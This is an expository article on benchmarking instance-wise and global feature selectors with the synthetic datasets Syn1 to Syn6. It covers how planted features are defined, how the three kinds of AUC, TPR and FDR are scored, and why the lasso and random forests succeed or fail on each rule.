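# Scoring Feature Selectors on Synthetic Data with Known Relevant Features

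## What is compared: selectors, planted features and scores

Feature selection finds the inputs in a dataset that matter for predicting an output. For example, a geneticist with expression levels for thousands of genes might want the few associated with a cancer diagnosis. Feature selection also helps explain prediction models that are too complicated to read directly. It identifies the inputs behind a prediction, and an expert can judge whether they make sense.

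Researchers often test feature selectors on artificial data. They generate random inputs, compute a label from some of them using a known rule, and check whether a method finds the inputs in the rule, which are called planted features. The best-known comparison uses six datasets, Syn1 to Syn6, each with 11 inputs and a yes-or-no label. It compares the lasso and tree ensembles, which are older statistical tools, with the neural networks L2X (2018), INVASE (2019) and TabNet (2021), and gives each method one AUC per dataset. The datasets are still in use. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) tests a new method and seven rivals on all six.

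### Why researchers plant the answer

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a study of heat maps for image classifiers, calls the correct explanation on real datasets "fundamentally ill-defined", because an explanation concerns what the trained network relied on, and the network may have learned a shortcut that no human would think of. For example, scoring heat maps against a person's outline of the bird in a photograph wrongly penalizes those that highlight the background if the network does use the background.

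The designer of a synthetic dataset knows which inputs are relevant and can control how hard they are to find. *Synthetic Data for Feature Selection* (Kamalov, Sulieman and Cherukuri, 2022) lists several properties that can be varied, including the number of irrelevant and correlated inputs, the amount of noise, and how nonlinear the rule is. Such datasets were in use before neural selectors. In the XOR dataset, the label depends on two inputs, neither of which predicts it alone. In the CorrAL dataset, the label is (X1 and X2) or (X3 and X4), X5 is irrelevant, and X6 is a decoy that matches the label 75% of the time without causing it.

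Kamalov and his co-authors reused the CorrAL rule in a harder setting, with 100 inputs and only 50 samples. Four inputs were relevant, four were exact negations of the relevant ones, two matched the label 70% of the time, and 90 were noise. They ran recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly fits a linear classifier and drops the weakest input. Over ten random versions of the data, only one of the eight relevant or negated inputs had a median rank in the top four, and it was a negation. On a real table with 100 columns, where the relevant inputs are unknown, someone could have mistaken the top-ranked inputs for relevant ones.

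Planting features determines what the data depend on, but it does not fully determine what a particular model learns from the data. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, describes the usual inference that an accurate model probably uses the planted feature if that feature is the only information about the class. This inference fails when the generator accidentally leaves another difference between the classes that the model can use.

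### One list or many

Ellinson and her co-authors give the example of a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warmer days. A global selector returns one list of features for the whole dataset, so the best it can do here is name all five inputs, including temperature. An instance-wise selector returns a separate list for each data point. For a day in January it would list temperature and sales of coffee and hot chocolate, and for a day in July, temperature and sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018), the paper behind L2X, introduced instance-wise selection as a way of interpreting models.

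Temperature is a switch feature here, an input that determines which other inputs matter. In Syn4 to Syn6, the switch is the sign of X11. Some papers call switch features control flow features. Grading an instance-wise selector requires knowing which features are relevant for each data point. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) objects that several earlier benchmarks for tabular data identify relevant features only for the dataset as a whole, which is not enough to grade explanations of single cases.

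The formal goal of instance-wise selection is to find, for each data point x, the smallest set S of inputs for which

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x)

where x_S holds the values of the inputs in S. In words, someone who sees only the chosen values should give the label the same odds as someone who sees the whole row. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, credit this statement to Yoon et al. (2019), in *INVASE*.

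Under this definition, S can contain fewer inputs than the rule does. Another rule from Kamalov's collection is Y = X1 and (X2 or X3), where each input is a coin flip. If X1 = 0, the label must be 0, so S is {X1}. If X1 = 1 and X2 = X3 = 0, the two zeros fix the label, so S is {X2, X3}. If all three inputs are 1, {X1, X2} and {X1, X3} are equally correct. S never contains all three inputs, so scoring every row against {X1, X2, X3} would penalize a perfect selector.

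This problem mostly doesn't affect Syn1 to Syn6. Their inputs are continuous and their labels noisy, so an exact coincidence of this sort has probability zero, and the smallest sufficient set is the planted list. Near-coincidences still occur. In Syn1, for example, the odds of the label depend on the product of X1 and X2, so X2 hardly changes them on rows where X1 is close to zero.

Most of the neural methods use two networks, a selector and a predictor. The selector reads the full row and outputs a mask, a vector with one entry per input that marks which inputs to keep and which to hide. The predictor then predicts the label from the masked row. Because the predictor takes a fixed number of inputs, each method must replace the hidden values. L2X uses zero, other methods use the feature's mean, and Hide&Seek draws a random value from the feature's distribution. Methods also differ in how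 they turn a mask into a list of selected inputs. Hide&Seek, whose mask entries run from 0 to 1, selects an input when its entry exceeds 0.5. L2X selects the k inputs with the largest weights, where the user chooses k.

The true probabilities are unknown outside synthetic data, so the equality above cannot be checked directly. INVASE and its successors instead minimise the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is the expected value of log p(y | x) − log p(y | x_S). The first term does not depend on S, so they choose S to give the true label a high probability under the predictor, with a penalty for selecting many inputs. Training therefore uses good prediction from few inputs as a proxy for a correct explanation, and evaluation by test AUC also uses good prediction as a proxy.

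### Three numbers called AUC

Suppose a model gives every data point a score, and somebody draws one positive and one negative at random. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the chance that the positive has the higher score. For P positives and N negatives it is

AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (P × N)

The ROC curve plots the share of positives above a cut-off against the share of negatives above it as the cut-off is lowered step by step. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, a guide for clinical diagnosis, credits Hanley and McNeil with showing in 1982 that the area under the curve (AUC) equals the Wilcoxon U statistic, a count of correctly ordered pairs. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a predictor that halves all its probabilities keeps the same AUC.

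Papers on feature selection apply this one formula to three different problems.

| Name | What the scores rank | A positive is | Where the scores come from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test AUC | unseen data points | a point with label 1 | a predictor that sees the selected features |
| Ranking AUC | the inputs | a planted feature | the method's importance scores |
| Evaluator AUC | unseen data points | a point with label 1 | a separate model, trained on randomly masked inputs, that sees the selected features |

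The well-known table reports test AUC, which is computed without the list of planted features. The labels in the six datasets are random draws, so even an ideal predictor that used the exact rule would put some pairs in the wrong order. The AUC of that predictor, called the ceiling AUC, is the limit on test AUC and is below 1.

Jethani and colleagues introduced evaluator AUC, written eAUROC in the papers, to check for leakage, meaning information about the label or a hidden feature that reaches the predictor through the pattern of the mask instead of the values shown. Evaluator AUC and test AUC can rank methods differently. On the Syn4 rule, INVASE had a higher test AUC than REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' own method (0.803 versus 0.782), but a lower evaluator AUC (0.740 versus 0.774).

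Ranking AUC compares importance scores directly with the planted list. Baer's xaitimesynth, a Python package for testing explanations of time-series classifiers, is a recent example. It builds each series from a background signal plus a pattern inside a known window, and stores the window as a mask of ones and zeros. The importance scores of the time steps are the predictions and the mask supplies the labels. In Baer's example, a series has 100 steps and the window covers 30 of them, so AUC is computed over 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs, each with one step inside the window and one outside.

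### Scoring one instance by hand

Three further scores compare a selection with the planted list. Let T be the planted features for an instance, S the selected ones, and r_j the position of input j when a method sorts all inputs from most to least important. Then

TPR = |S ∩ T| / |T|

FDR = |S \ T| / |S|

median rank = the median of r_j over the inputs j in T

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of planted features that the method selected. FDR, the false discovery rate, is the share of selected features that are not planted. It differs from the false positive rate on the horizontal axis of the ROC curve, which divides the number of wrongly selected features by the number of irrelevant features. Chen and colleagues evaluated L2X by the median rank of the planted features and plotted its spread over 10,000 instances. Lower is better, and the best possible value is 1.5 with two planted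 features and 2.5 with four.

In a made-up instance with 11 inputs, X1 and X2 are planted. A method scores X1 at 0.90, X7 at 0.60, X2 at 0.55 and everything else below 0.20. With a cut-off of 0.5, it selects X1, X7 and X2, so the TPR is 100% and the FDR is 1/3. The planted features rank first and third, so their median rank is 2. If the method must instead return exactly two features, it selects X1 and X7, and both TPR and FDR become 50%, even though the scores are the same.

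The choice of k therefore affects comparisons of FDR. Ellinson and colleagues set k = 5 for SHAP, LIME and L2X on Syn4, where five inputs are relevant when X11 is positive and three when it is negative. They acknowledge that this can overstate the FDR. When X11 is negative, even a perfect ranking must include two irrelevant inputs in its top five, which gives an FDR of 40% on that half of the data and 20% on average over the dataset. This minimum does not apply to Hide&Seek, INVASE and REAL-X, which determine how many inputs to select themselves.

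The ranking AUC of the made-up instance compares each of the 2 planted features with each of the 9 others, which gives 18 pairs. Only one pair is in the wrong order, X7 above X2, so the AUC is 17/18, or 0.944. Each swapped pair lowers the AUC by 1/18, about 0.056, so without ties one instance can have only 19 different scores. A gap of 0.05 between two methods would be large for test AUC on 10,000 points, but here it is less than one swapped pair per instance. Averaging over many instances smooths these steps but does not remove an error that a method makes every time. For example, a method that always ranks X1 first and X2 last orders 9 of the 18 pairs correctly and scores 0.5, the average for random scores, even though it always finds one of the two planted features.

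Precision-recall AUC separates those two cases, which is one reason to report it when there are few planted features. Precision is 1 − FDR, and recall is TPR. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each planted feature's rank. The method that ranks X1 first and X2 last among the 11 inputs gets (1 + 2/11)/2 = 0.59, while a random ordering averages about 0.35. The made-up instance gets (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

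Statisticians disagree about how much weight the precision-recall AUC deserves. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued for this measure when positives are rare, because false positives can then lower precision sharply while barely raising the false positive rate. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that it is better for such data. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, raise the objection that matters most for planted features. They simulated classifiers of fixed skill and changed only the ratio of positives to negatives, from 1:1 to 1:99. The ROC AUC stayed the same while the precision-recall AUC changed drastically. Neither subtracting the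 chance level, dividing by it nor rescaling removed the effect.

Precision-recall scores from Syn1, which has two planted features, and Syn2, which has four, are not on the same scale. Ranking AUCs from the two datasets at least share a chance level of 0.5. Baer's package offers a normalisation to make precision-recall scores comparable, but the simulations are a reason to be careful with it.

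## How the six standard datasets are built

A short program can generate all six datasets. For each row it does three things:

1. It draws 11 inputs, X1 to X11, independently from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).
2. It computes a number U from some of the inputs, using the rule of the dataset.
3. It draws the label Y at random, with P(Y=1) = 1/(1 + e^U).

When U is 0, the two labels are equally likely. Label 1 becomes less likely as U increases, the reverse of the standard logistic convention. The usual size is 10,000 rows each for training and testing. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) also gives its random seeds, 0 for the training rows and 100 for the test rows.

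Ellinson and colleagues print the six rules as follows:

- Syn1: U = X1·X2
- Syn2: U = X3² + X4² + X5² + X6² − 4
- Syn3: U = −10 sin(0.2·X7) + |X8| + X9 + e^(−X10) − 2.4
- Syn4: the Syn1 rule if X11 < 0, otherwise the Syn2 rule
- Syn5: the Syn1 rule if X11 < 0, otherwise the Syn3 rule
- Syn6: the Syn2 rule if X11 < 0, otherwise the Syn3 rule

The constants 4 and 2.4 keep the two labels roughly balanced. The square of a standard normal input averages 1, so the four squares in Syn2 sum to 4 on average. In Syn3, |X8| averages 0.80 and e^(−X10) averages 1.65, for a total of 2.45, and the other two terms average zero.

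The rules imply these planted features:

| Dataset | Planted if X11 < 0 | Planted if X11 ≥ 0 | Never planted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syn1 | X1, X2 | X1, X2 | X3 to X11 |
| Syn2 | X3 to X6 | X3 to X6 | X1, X2, X7 to X11 |
| Syn3 | X7 to X10 | X7 to X10 | X1 to X6, X11 |
| Syn4 | X1, X2, X11 | X3 to X6, X11 | X7 to X10 |
| Syn5 | X1, X2, X11 | X7 to X10, X11 | X3 to X6 |
| Syn6 | X3 to X6, X11 | X7 to X10, X11 | X1, X2 |

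Picking inputs at random does better on datasets with more planted inputs. Its average FDR is 82% on Syn1, where 2 of the 11 inputs are planted, and 55% on Syn6, where 5 are.

### One row of Syn4

Suppose a row has X1 = 1.5, X2 = 0.8, X3 = 0.2, X4 = −0.4, X5 = 1.0, X6 = 0.6 and X11 = −0.3. Because X11 is negative, the Syn1 rule applies, and U = 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The probability of label 1 is 1/(1 + e^1.2) = 1/(1 + 3.32) = 0.23. The program then draws a number between 0 and 1. If it draws 0.61, the row gets label 0 because 0.61 is above 0.23. The planted features for this row are X1, X2 and X11.

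If X11 changes to 0.3 and everything else stays the same, the Syn2 rule applies, so U = 0.04 + 0.16 + 1.00 + 0.36 − 4 = −2.44, and the probability of label 1 rises to 0.92. The planted features are now X3, X4, X5, X6 and X11. Raising X11 from 0.3 to 2 has no effect, since only its sign enters the rule. Jethani and colleagues describe the process as a tree in which X11 determines the branch but appears in neither final formula.

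### What each rule tests

Syn1 tests whether a method can find two inputs that matter only in combination. Neither X1 nor X2 says anything about the label by itself, and the proof is short. Fix X1 at some value a. If X2 equals b, the probability of label 1 is 1/(1 + e^(ab)), and if X2 equals −b, it is 1/(1 + e^(−ab)). These two probabilities always add up to 1:

1/(1 + e^(ab)) + 1/(1 + e^(−ab)) = 1/(1 + e^(ab)) + e^(ab)/(e^(ab) + 1) = 1

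The normal distribution is symmetric, so b and −b are equally likely, and the average over each such pair is 1/2. Therefore P(Y=1 | X1 = a) = 1/2 for every a. Swapping the two inputs gives the same result for X2.

Together, the two inputs help predict the label. Label 1 has a probability of about 63% when their signs differ and about 37% when they agree. Even someone who knows the rule can therefore predict only about 63% of the labels correctly, which is why Syn1 has the lowest ceiling AUC of the six datasets.

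A method that scores inputs one at a time cannot find X1 and X2, however many rows it has. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* set L2X to choose a single input per row on Syn1. By the same proof, one value cannot shift the probability of the label from 50%, so L2X can beat a test AUC of 0.5 only through leakage. For example, the selector could choose X1 when the product of X1 and X2 is positive and X2 when it is negative, and the predictor could learn to predict the label from which input was chosen.

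Each planted input in Syn2 is informative alone, but a linear model cannot use that information. The probability of label 1 is 68% when X3 is 0 and 14% when X3 is 2 or −2. Flipping the sign of X3 leaves U unchanged, and positive and negative values are equally common, so X3 averages zero within each label and its correlation with the label is exactly zero. A logistic regression with unlimited data would also have a weight of zero on X3. By symmetry, the weights w and −w fit equally well, and because the loss is convex, a weight of zero fits at least as well as either. Label 1 is more likely than not inside a ball of radius 2 around the origin of the four planted inputs, and no flat boundary separates the inside of a ball from the outside.

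Syn3 is the easiest of the first three for a linear model. It is additive, meaning that each input contributes its own term to U regardless of the others. The sine term is almost a straight line because 0.2·X7 rarely leaves the range from −0.6 to 0.6. At X7 = 2 it equals −3.89, compared with −4 for −2·X7. X9 enters linearly, and e^(−X10) falls steadily as X10 rises. Only |X8| has no linear effect, because of the same symmetry as in Syn2.

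X8 is also the weakest of the four relevant features in Syn3. |X8| contributes 0.36 of U's variance of about 9.9, or less than 4%. A method that penalizes the number of selected inputs loses the least by dropping X8, so a missing X8 doesn't necessarily mean that the method failed to fit the data.

Syn4 to Syn6 test whether a method can change its list of selected features from row to row. The method has to learn which rule applies on each side of X11 = 0 and keep X11 on the list on both sides. X11 is hard to notice in isolation, since in Syn4 label 1 has a 50% chance when X11 is negative and a 56% chance otherwise. In 38% of rows, X11 is between −0.5 and 0.5, where a small error in locating the boundary gives the wrong list. Only Syn6 has a correct list of the same length on both sides, so a method that must return a fixed number of features is at no disadvantage there.

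### From four datasets to six

The datasets are based on four 10-input datasets that Chen and colleagues used to test L2X in 2018. They adapted the first three from earlier work on feature selection and designed the fourth for instance-wise selection.

- XOR: U = X1·X2
- Orange skin: U = X1² + X2² + X3² + X4² − 4
- Nonlinear additive: U = −100 sin(2·X1) + 2|X2| + X3 + e^(−X4)
- Switch: X1 comes from one of two normal distributions, centred at 3 and −3. One of them leads to the orange skin rule on X2 to X5, and the other to the additive rule on X6 to X9.

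Chen and colleagues made P(Y=1) proportional to e^U, so a larger U makes label 1 more likely. Later papers reversed the sign of the exponent, which only swaps the names of the two labels. This change does not affect which features are relevant or the AUC of a good predictor.

In the additive rule printed by Chen and colleagues, the sine term has a factor of 100. It exceeds 5 in absolute value on about 97% of rows, while the other three terms together average about 3.2. X1 alone nearly determines the label on most rows, although the scoring counts X2, X3 and X4 as equally relevant. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on each dataset, then used six methods to explain the network. They took its error rate as evidence that it had captured the important features. Under the printed additive rule, however, a network that ignored X2 to X4 would mislabel only about 1% more rows, so a low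 error rate is weak evidence that it used them.

L2X had the best median rank on the additive and switch datasets. On XOR, it tied for first with DeepLIFT and SHAP, two methods that divide a prediction among the inputs. All six methods came close to the best possible score on the orange skin dataset.

The 2018 switch dataset was easier than Syn4 to Syn6 in one respect, because its switch values are centred at 3 and −3 and fewer than 1% of them fall within 0.5 of zero. Its description is inconsistent, since the recipe assigns X2 to X5 to the distribution centred at 3, but the discussion a few lines later assigns them to the one centred at −3. Anyone rebuilding the dataset has to use the formula to determine which is right, because a grader with the two cases swapped would mark every correctly selected feature wrong except the switch.

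Peng, Fang and Li (2023), in *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking*, credit the six datasets with 11 inputs to Yoon et al., whose INVASE paper appeared in 2019. Among other papers, Jethani and colleagues credit L2X and INVASE jointly, and Ellinson and colleagues describe the data of both as the same. INVASE uses the product and four-squares rules from L2X on renumbered inputs, but changes the additive rule. It reduces the sine's amplitude and frequency to a tenth, halves the weight on the absolute value, and adds a constant.

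Published variants have multiplied since, sometimes under the same names:

- *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (2022) keeps the additive rule from the L2X paper, factor of 100 included, and moves the switch to the tenth input.
- Jethani and colleagues use the standard rules but call Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6 S1, S2 and S3.
- *ProtoGate* (2023) calls its datasets Syn1, Syn2 and Syn3, but all three contain a switch, and their formulas differ from the standard ones. Its labels are also not random: a row gets label 1 exactly when U is negative, so a perfect predictor could reach an AUC of 1.
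- Peng and colleagues print a hybrid additive rule, −10 sin(2·X7) + 2|X8| + X9 + e^(−X10), with no constant.

The hybrid rule affects how to read their results, because they copied the scores of every rival method from the INVASE paper and ran only their own. On Syn3 they report a TPR of 96.8% for their method against 92.0% for INVASE. If they generated data from the rule as printed, the two figures come from different datasets, which may explain part of the gap. The printed rule may also be a mistake in the text. Their Syn2 has three squares, on X1 to X3, while their Syn4 has the usual four, on X3 to X6, so the Syn2 formula looks like a misprint. But the hybrid rule appears in Syn3, Syn5 and Syn6, which is harder to explain as a typing error.

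### What the recipe leaves out

All 11 inputs are independent, so no irrelevant input can serve as a proxy for a relevant one. Real tables contain many such proxies, as the CorrAL dataset was meant to show by including a decoy. Each row also has few irrelevant inputs, at most nine, and only two of Syn6's inputs are irrelevant in every row. Peng et al. and Ellinson et al. have both added versions with correlated inputs, and Peng et al. also report results with 100 inputs.

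Each dataset also has 10,000 training rows, or about 900 per input, whereas the hard dataset of Kamalov et al. had 50 rows for 100 inputs. A ranking on Syn1 to Syn6 therefore doesn't penalize a method for needing many rows.

Each switching rule has one switch feature with one threshold, and its two branches share no planted feature except the switch. Real rules may be less simple. In the café example, coffee sales mattered in both kinds of weather. *ProtoGate*'s altered rules include such overlaps. In its first dataset, for example, X3 matters on both sides of the switch.

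The threshold is also zero, the value L2X gives its predictor in place of a hidden input. A continuous X11 is never exactly zero in the data, so the predictor can detect with certainty when X11 is hidden. A selector that hides X11 only when it is positive therefore reveals to the predictor which rule to apply.

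## Lasso and tree ensembles: one feature list for all instances

The lasso and tree ensembles, the two older tools in the comparison, are global selectors, meaning they choose one list of features for all rows. That list can be exactly right on Syn1 to Syn3, where the same features matter in every row, but not on Syn4 to Syn6, where the relevant features depend on the sign of X11.

### How the lasso discards inputs

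The lasso is a linear model with a limit on the total size of its coefficients. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced it for predicting a number y. It chooses an intercept a and coefficients w_j that minimise

Σ_i (y_i − a − Σ_j w_j x_ij)², subject to Σ_j |w_j| ≤ t

For yes-or-no labels, coded here as 1 and −1, the logistic loss replaces the squared error. Software usually turns the limit t into a penalty of strength λ:

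(1/n) Σ_i log(1 + e^(−y_i (a + Σ_j w_j x_ij))) + λ Σ_j |w_j|

The absolute values in the penalty set some coefficients to exactly zero. Suppose w_j is zero and we change it to a small value δ. The penalty rises by λ|δ|, and the loss falls by at most |g_j|·|δ|, where g_j is the average over all rows of x_ij times the prediction error (the label, as 0 or 1, minus the predicted probability). If |g_j| is no larger than λ, the change cannot lower the sum of loss and penalty, so w_j stays at zero. Ridge regression's squared penalty rises by only λδ², which is less than the fall in loss when δ is small enough, so ridge regression almost never sets a coefficient to zero.

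With squared error and uncorrelated inputs, the lasso moves every least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ and sets those smaller than λ in absolute value to zero (the formula is in Ryan Tibshirani's lecture notes *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*). With λ = 0.2, coefficients of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.1 become 0.7, 0.1 and 0. In the 1996 paper, the lasso kept three of eight clinical measures for predicting a blood marker in men awaiting prostate surgery: cancer volume, prostate weight and invasion of the seminal vesicles. A search for the best subset of inputs chose the same three.

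Before any input has entered the model, g_j is the covariance between input j and the label. In Syn1 and Syn2 this covariance is zero for both the planted and the irrelevant inputs, so the lasso cannot use it to tell them apart. In Syn3, every planted input except X8 has a linear effect that the lasso can use. On average, U falls by 1.96 for each unit of X7, rises by 1 for each unit of X9 and falls by 1.65 for each unit of X10.

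The lecture notes also list conditions under which the lasso finds exactly the right inputs with a probability that approaches 1. One is that no irrelevant input is too easy to predict from the relevant ones, which holds here because the inputs are independent. Another is that the label follows a linear rule, which is not true of Syn1 and Syn2. Adding the squares and pairwise products of the 11 inputs as extra columns, for 77 columns in all, could fix this because U is linear in those columns, but it requires guessing the form of the rule in advance.

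### The 2026 rerun

Ellinson and colleagues ran the lasso and a random forest on all six datasets for their Hide&Seek paper (ICML 2026). They trained each method on 10,000 rows and tested it on another 10,000. They computed TPR and FDR for each test row and averaged them over the rows. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random seeds and reported the medians.

The lasso and the forest rank inputs but do not say how many to keep. Ellinson and colleagues therefore told them the length of the list, k, which they took from the true number of planted features:

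| Dataset | k | Lasso TPR/FDR (%) | Random forest TPR/FDR (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syn1 | 2 | 0/100 | 100/0 |
| Syn2 | 4 | 50/50 | 100/0 |
| Syn3 | 4 | 75/25 | 100/0 |
| Syn4 | 5 | 58/55 | 67/40 |
| Syn5 | 5 | 56/50 | 67/40 |
| Syn6 | 5 | 60/40 | 60/40 |

They also explained a discrepancy in the definition of Syn3. The INVASE paper prints the same hybrid rule as Peng and colleagues, who probably took it from there, but its code uses the standard rule, as did Ellinson and colleagues. The choice matters for the lasso because the standard rule's sine term is nearly straight, which suits a linear model, while the hybrid rule's 10 sin(2·X7) changes direction at about X7 = 0.8 and −0.8.

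The lasso's 0/100 on Syn1 is the score to expect from guessing. Picking 2 of the 11 inputs at random misses both planted ones 65% of the time, so the median of 20 such picks is 0/100 nearly nine times in ten. Guessing could also produce the 50/50 on Syn2, where random lists of four average 36/64 and the median of 20 of them reaches 50/50 or better about three times in ten. On Syn3, the score fits a list of X7, X9, X10 and one input chosen by noise. X8 is as uncorrelated with the label as the seven irrelevant inputs, so it is no more likely than any of them to be the fourth input.

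The penalty may have done little in these runs. Ellinson and colleagues' appendix doesn't give its strength. They used scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* class in Python, whose default strength, according to its documentation, is 1 divided by the number of rows, or 0.0001 here. By chance alone, an irrelevant input's covariance with the label typically differs from zero by about 0.005, far more than 0.0001. With the default, nearly all 11 coefficients would be nonzero, and the list would depend only on their ranking.

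### How trees rank inputs

A decision tree splits the rows into two groups by comparing one input with a cut-off, then splits each group again. At each split, it chooses the input and cut-off that make the labels within each group most uniform. A random forest grows many trees on resampled rows, considers a random subset of inputs at each split, and averages the trees' predictions. Gradient boosting grows trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier trees.

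Melikechi, Dunson and Miller (2024), in *Nonparametric IPSS*, give the standard formulas. A group in which a share p of the rows has label 1 has a Gini impurity of 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 for a single label. The gain of a split is the impurity of the group minus the average impurity of its two parts, weighted by their sizes. With a little algebra, the gain is

2 · w_L · w_R · (p_L − p_R)²

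where w_L and w_R are the shares of the rows on the left and right, and p_L and p_R are the shares of label 1 among them. The impurity importance of an input is the sum of the gains of all splits on that input, averaged over the trees. Scikit-learn also gives more weight to splits that affect more rows.

In Syn2, this criterion works from the first split. About 6% of the rows with X3 above 2 have label 1, compared with 56% overall, so even this extreme cut has a gain of about 0.012. The forest can find X8 in Syn3 the same way, because very large and very small values of X8 both raise U. Unlike the lasso, which needs a trend across an input's whole range, a tree needs only a cut-off with different proportions of label 1 on its two sides.

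In Syn1, neither X1 nor X2 predicts the label alone, so p_L = p_R at every cut and the true gain of the first split is zero. In a sample of 10,000 rows, chance produces small gains, about 0.00005 at a typical cut and usually less than 0.001 at the best cut on any input. The tree chooses the cut with the largest of these gains, so its first split is nearly random.

Suppose a tree happens to cut at X1 = 0. Among the rows with positive X1, label 1 has a probability of about 37% when X2 is positive and 63% when X2 is negative. A cut at X2 = 0 therefore gains 2 × 1/4 × 0.26² = 0.034, at least 30 times the chance gain that led to the cut at X1 = 0. The gain is the same among the rows with negative X1, where the two probabilities are swapped.

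The forest in the rerun had 100 trees, each up to five splits deep. In Syn1, the first split is effectively random among the 11 inputs, so on average 18 of the 100 trees start with X1 or X2, and many of the others split on one of them further down. Once a tree has split on one of the two, splitting on the other gives a clear gain. Irrelevant inputs produce gains only by chance, so the forest ranks X1 and X2 first.

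However, impurity importance gives X2 almost all the credit in the four-group tree above, although neither X1 nor X2 is any use without the other. Averaging over many trees evens this out, because X2 comes first about as often as X1. Leo Breiman, who invented random forests, defined importance differently, in a passage quoted on the scikit-learn mailing list in *Breiman vs. scikit-learn definition of Feature Importance*. He shuffled the values of one input in the rows that a tree had not trained on and counted how many correct votes the tree lost. Under this definition, X1 and X2 get equal credit even in the four-group tree, since shuffling either one reduces the tree's accuracy from 63% to 50%. But in simulations by Melikechi and colleagues, impurity importance found more of the relevant features than the shuffling score did.

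### When the blind first split matters

With only eleven inputs, a tree can find the relevant ones by luck. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) proved in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* that luck is not enough in larger tables. In their setup, each input is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the target is x1·x2, so neither x1 nor x2 correlates with the target until the tree has split on the other. As a result, a tree that picks one best split at a time needs a number of rows that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The best possible tree needs a number of rows that grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, but finding it takes too much computation.

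The proof also covers forests, and it applies to any rule with a term that brings in two or more new inputs at once. By contrast, a tree can handle x1 + x2 + x1·x2·x3, because it can find x1 and x2 separately before it needs x3.

Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, tested a random forest and other selectors on synthetic datasets with 1,000 rows and up to 2,048 inputs. On a dataset with a ring-shaped rule, similar to Syn2, the forest ranked the two planted features first even among 2,048 inputs, although its predictions got worse as irrelevant inputs were added. The XOR dataset, similar to Syn1, was the only one of five on which the forest lost its clear lead over the other selectors. They attribute this to the first split, which leaves the proportions of the two labels unchanged.

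Competition from easier features makes the problem worse. In *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024) simulated the target 10(X1 − 0.5)(X2 − 0.5) + X3 + X4 + X5 + X6 plus noise, with inputs uniform between 0 and 1. The product accounts for about two thirds of the variance that the inputs explain. But splitting on any of X3 to X6 gives an immediate gain at every stage, so trees rarely split on X1 or X2. With 500 rows, the random forest had a mean squared error of 0.51, compared with 1.03 for always predicting the average. Interaction forests, which can split on two inputs in a single step, had an error of 0.15. Even a random forest trained on a million rows did worse than interaction forests trained on 5,000.

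Syn1 contains no such competitors, so the forest's perfect score there is weak evidence that it would find a product in a real table. The score also depends on being given k. X1 and X2 ranked first and second, but someone who didn't know how many features were relevant would still have to decide where to cut the list. One solution, from Melikechi and colleagues, is to compute importance scores on many random halves of the data and keep the inputs that repeatedly score high, with a cut-off that limits the expected number of false selections.

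### The best that one list can do

On Syn4, the forest scored 67/40, and the only list of five inputs with that score is X3, X4, X5, X6 and X11. When X11 is positive, these are exactly the planted features, so the TPR is 100% and the FDR is 0%. When X11 is negative, the planted features are X1, X2 and X11. The list contains one of these three, so the TPR is 33%, and four of its five entries are wrong, so the FDR is 80%. Each case covers half of the rows, so the averages are (100 + 33)/2 = 67 and (0 + 80)/2 = 40.

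Other lists give these scores on Syn4:

| List | TPR/FDR if X11 < 0 | TPR/FDR if X11 ≥ 0 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X11 | 33/0 | 20/0 | 27/0 |
| X1, X2, X11 | 100/0 | 20/67 | 60/33 |
| X3 to X6, X11 | 33/80 | 100/0 | 67/40 |
| X1 to X4, X11 | 100/40 | 60/40 | 80/40 |
| X1 to X6, X11 | 100/57 | 100/29 | 100/43 |

No single list can reach 100/0, because X11 is the only input that matters in every row. Any other input is irrelevant in at least half the rows, so a list of m inputs has an average FDR of at least (m − 1)/(2m). That minimum is 25% for two inputs, 40% for five and 43% for seven. The forest's 40% is the lowest possible FDR for a list of the required length. Hide&Seek, which makes a new list for each row, scored 99/4.

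The forest's TPR could have been higher, since X1 to X4 with X11 would score 80%. The gap arises because TPR gives X1 and X2 each a third of the score on their half of the rows, while X3 to X6 each get a fifth on theirs. The forest instead ranks inputs by how well they separate the labels. X3 to X6 do so from the first split, while X1 and X2 help only after splits on X11 and on each other. Splits on X3 to X6 also make X11 more useful. At the root, a cut at X11 = 0 gains only about 0.002, because label 1 has a share of 50% on one side and 56% on the other. Among the rows with X3 above 2, the shares are 50% and about 6%, and the same cut gains about 0.1.

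Syn5 works the same way, with X7 to X10 in place of X3 to X6, and the forest again scored 67/40. The lasso scored 58/55 on Syn4, close to the 56/56 average for lists made up of X11, which has a weak linear effect, and four other features chosen at random.

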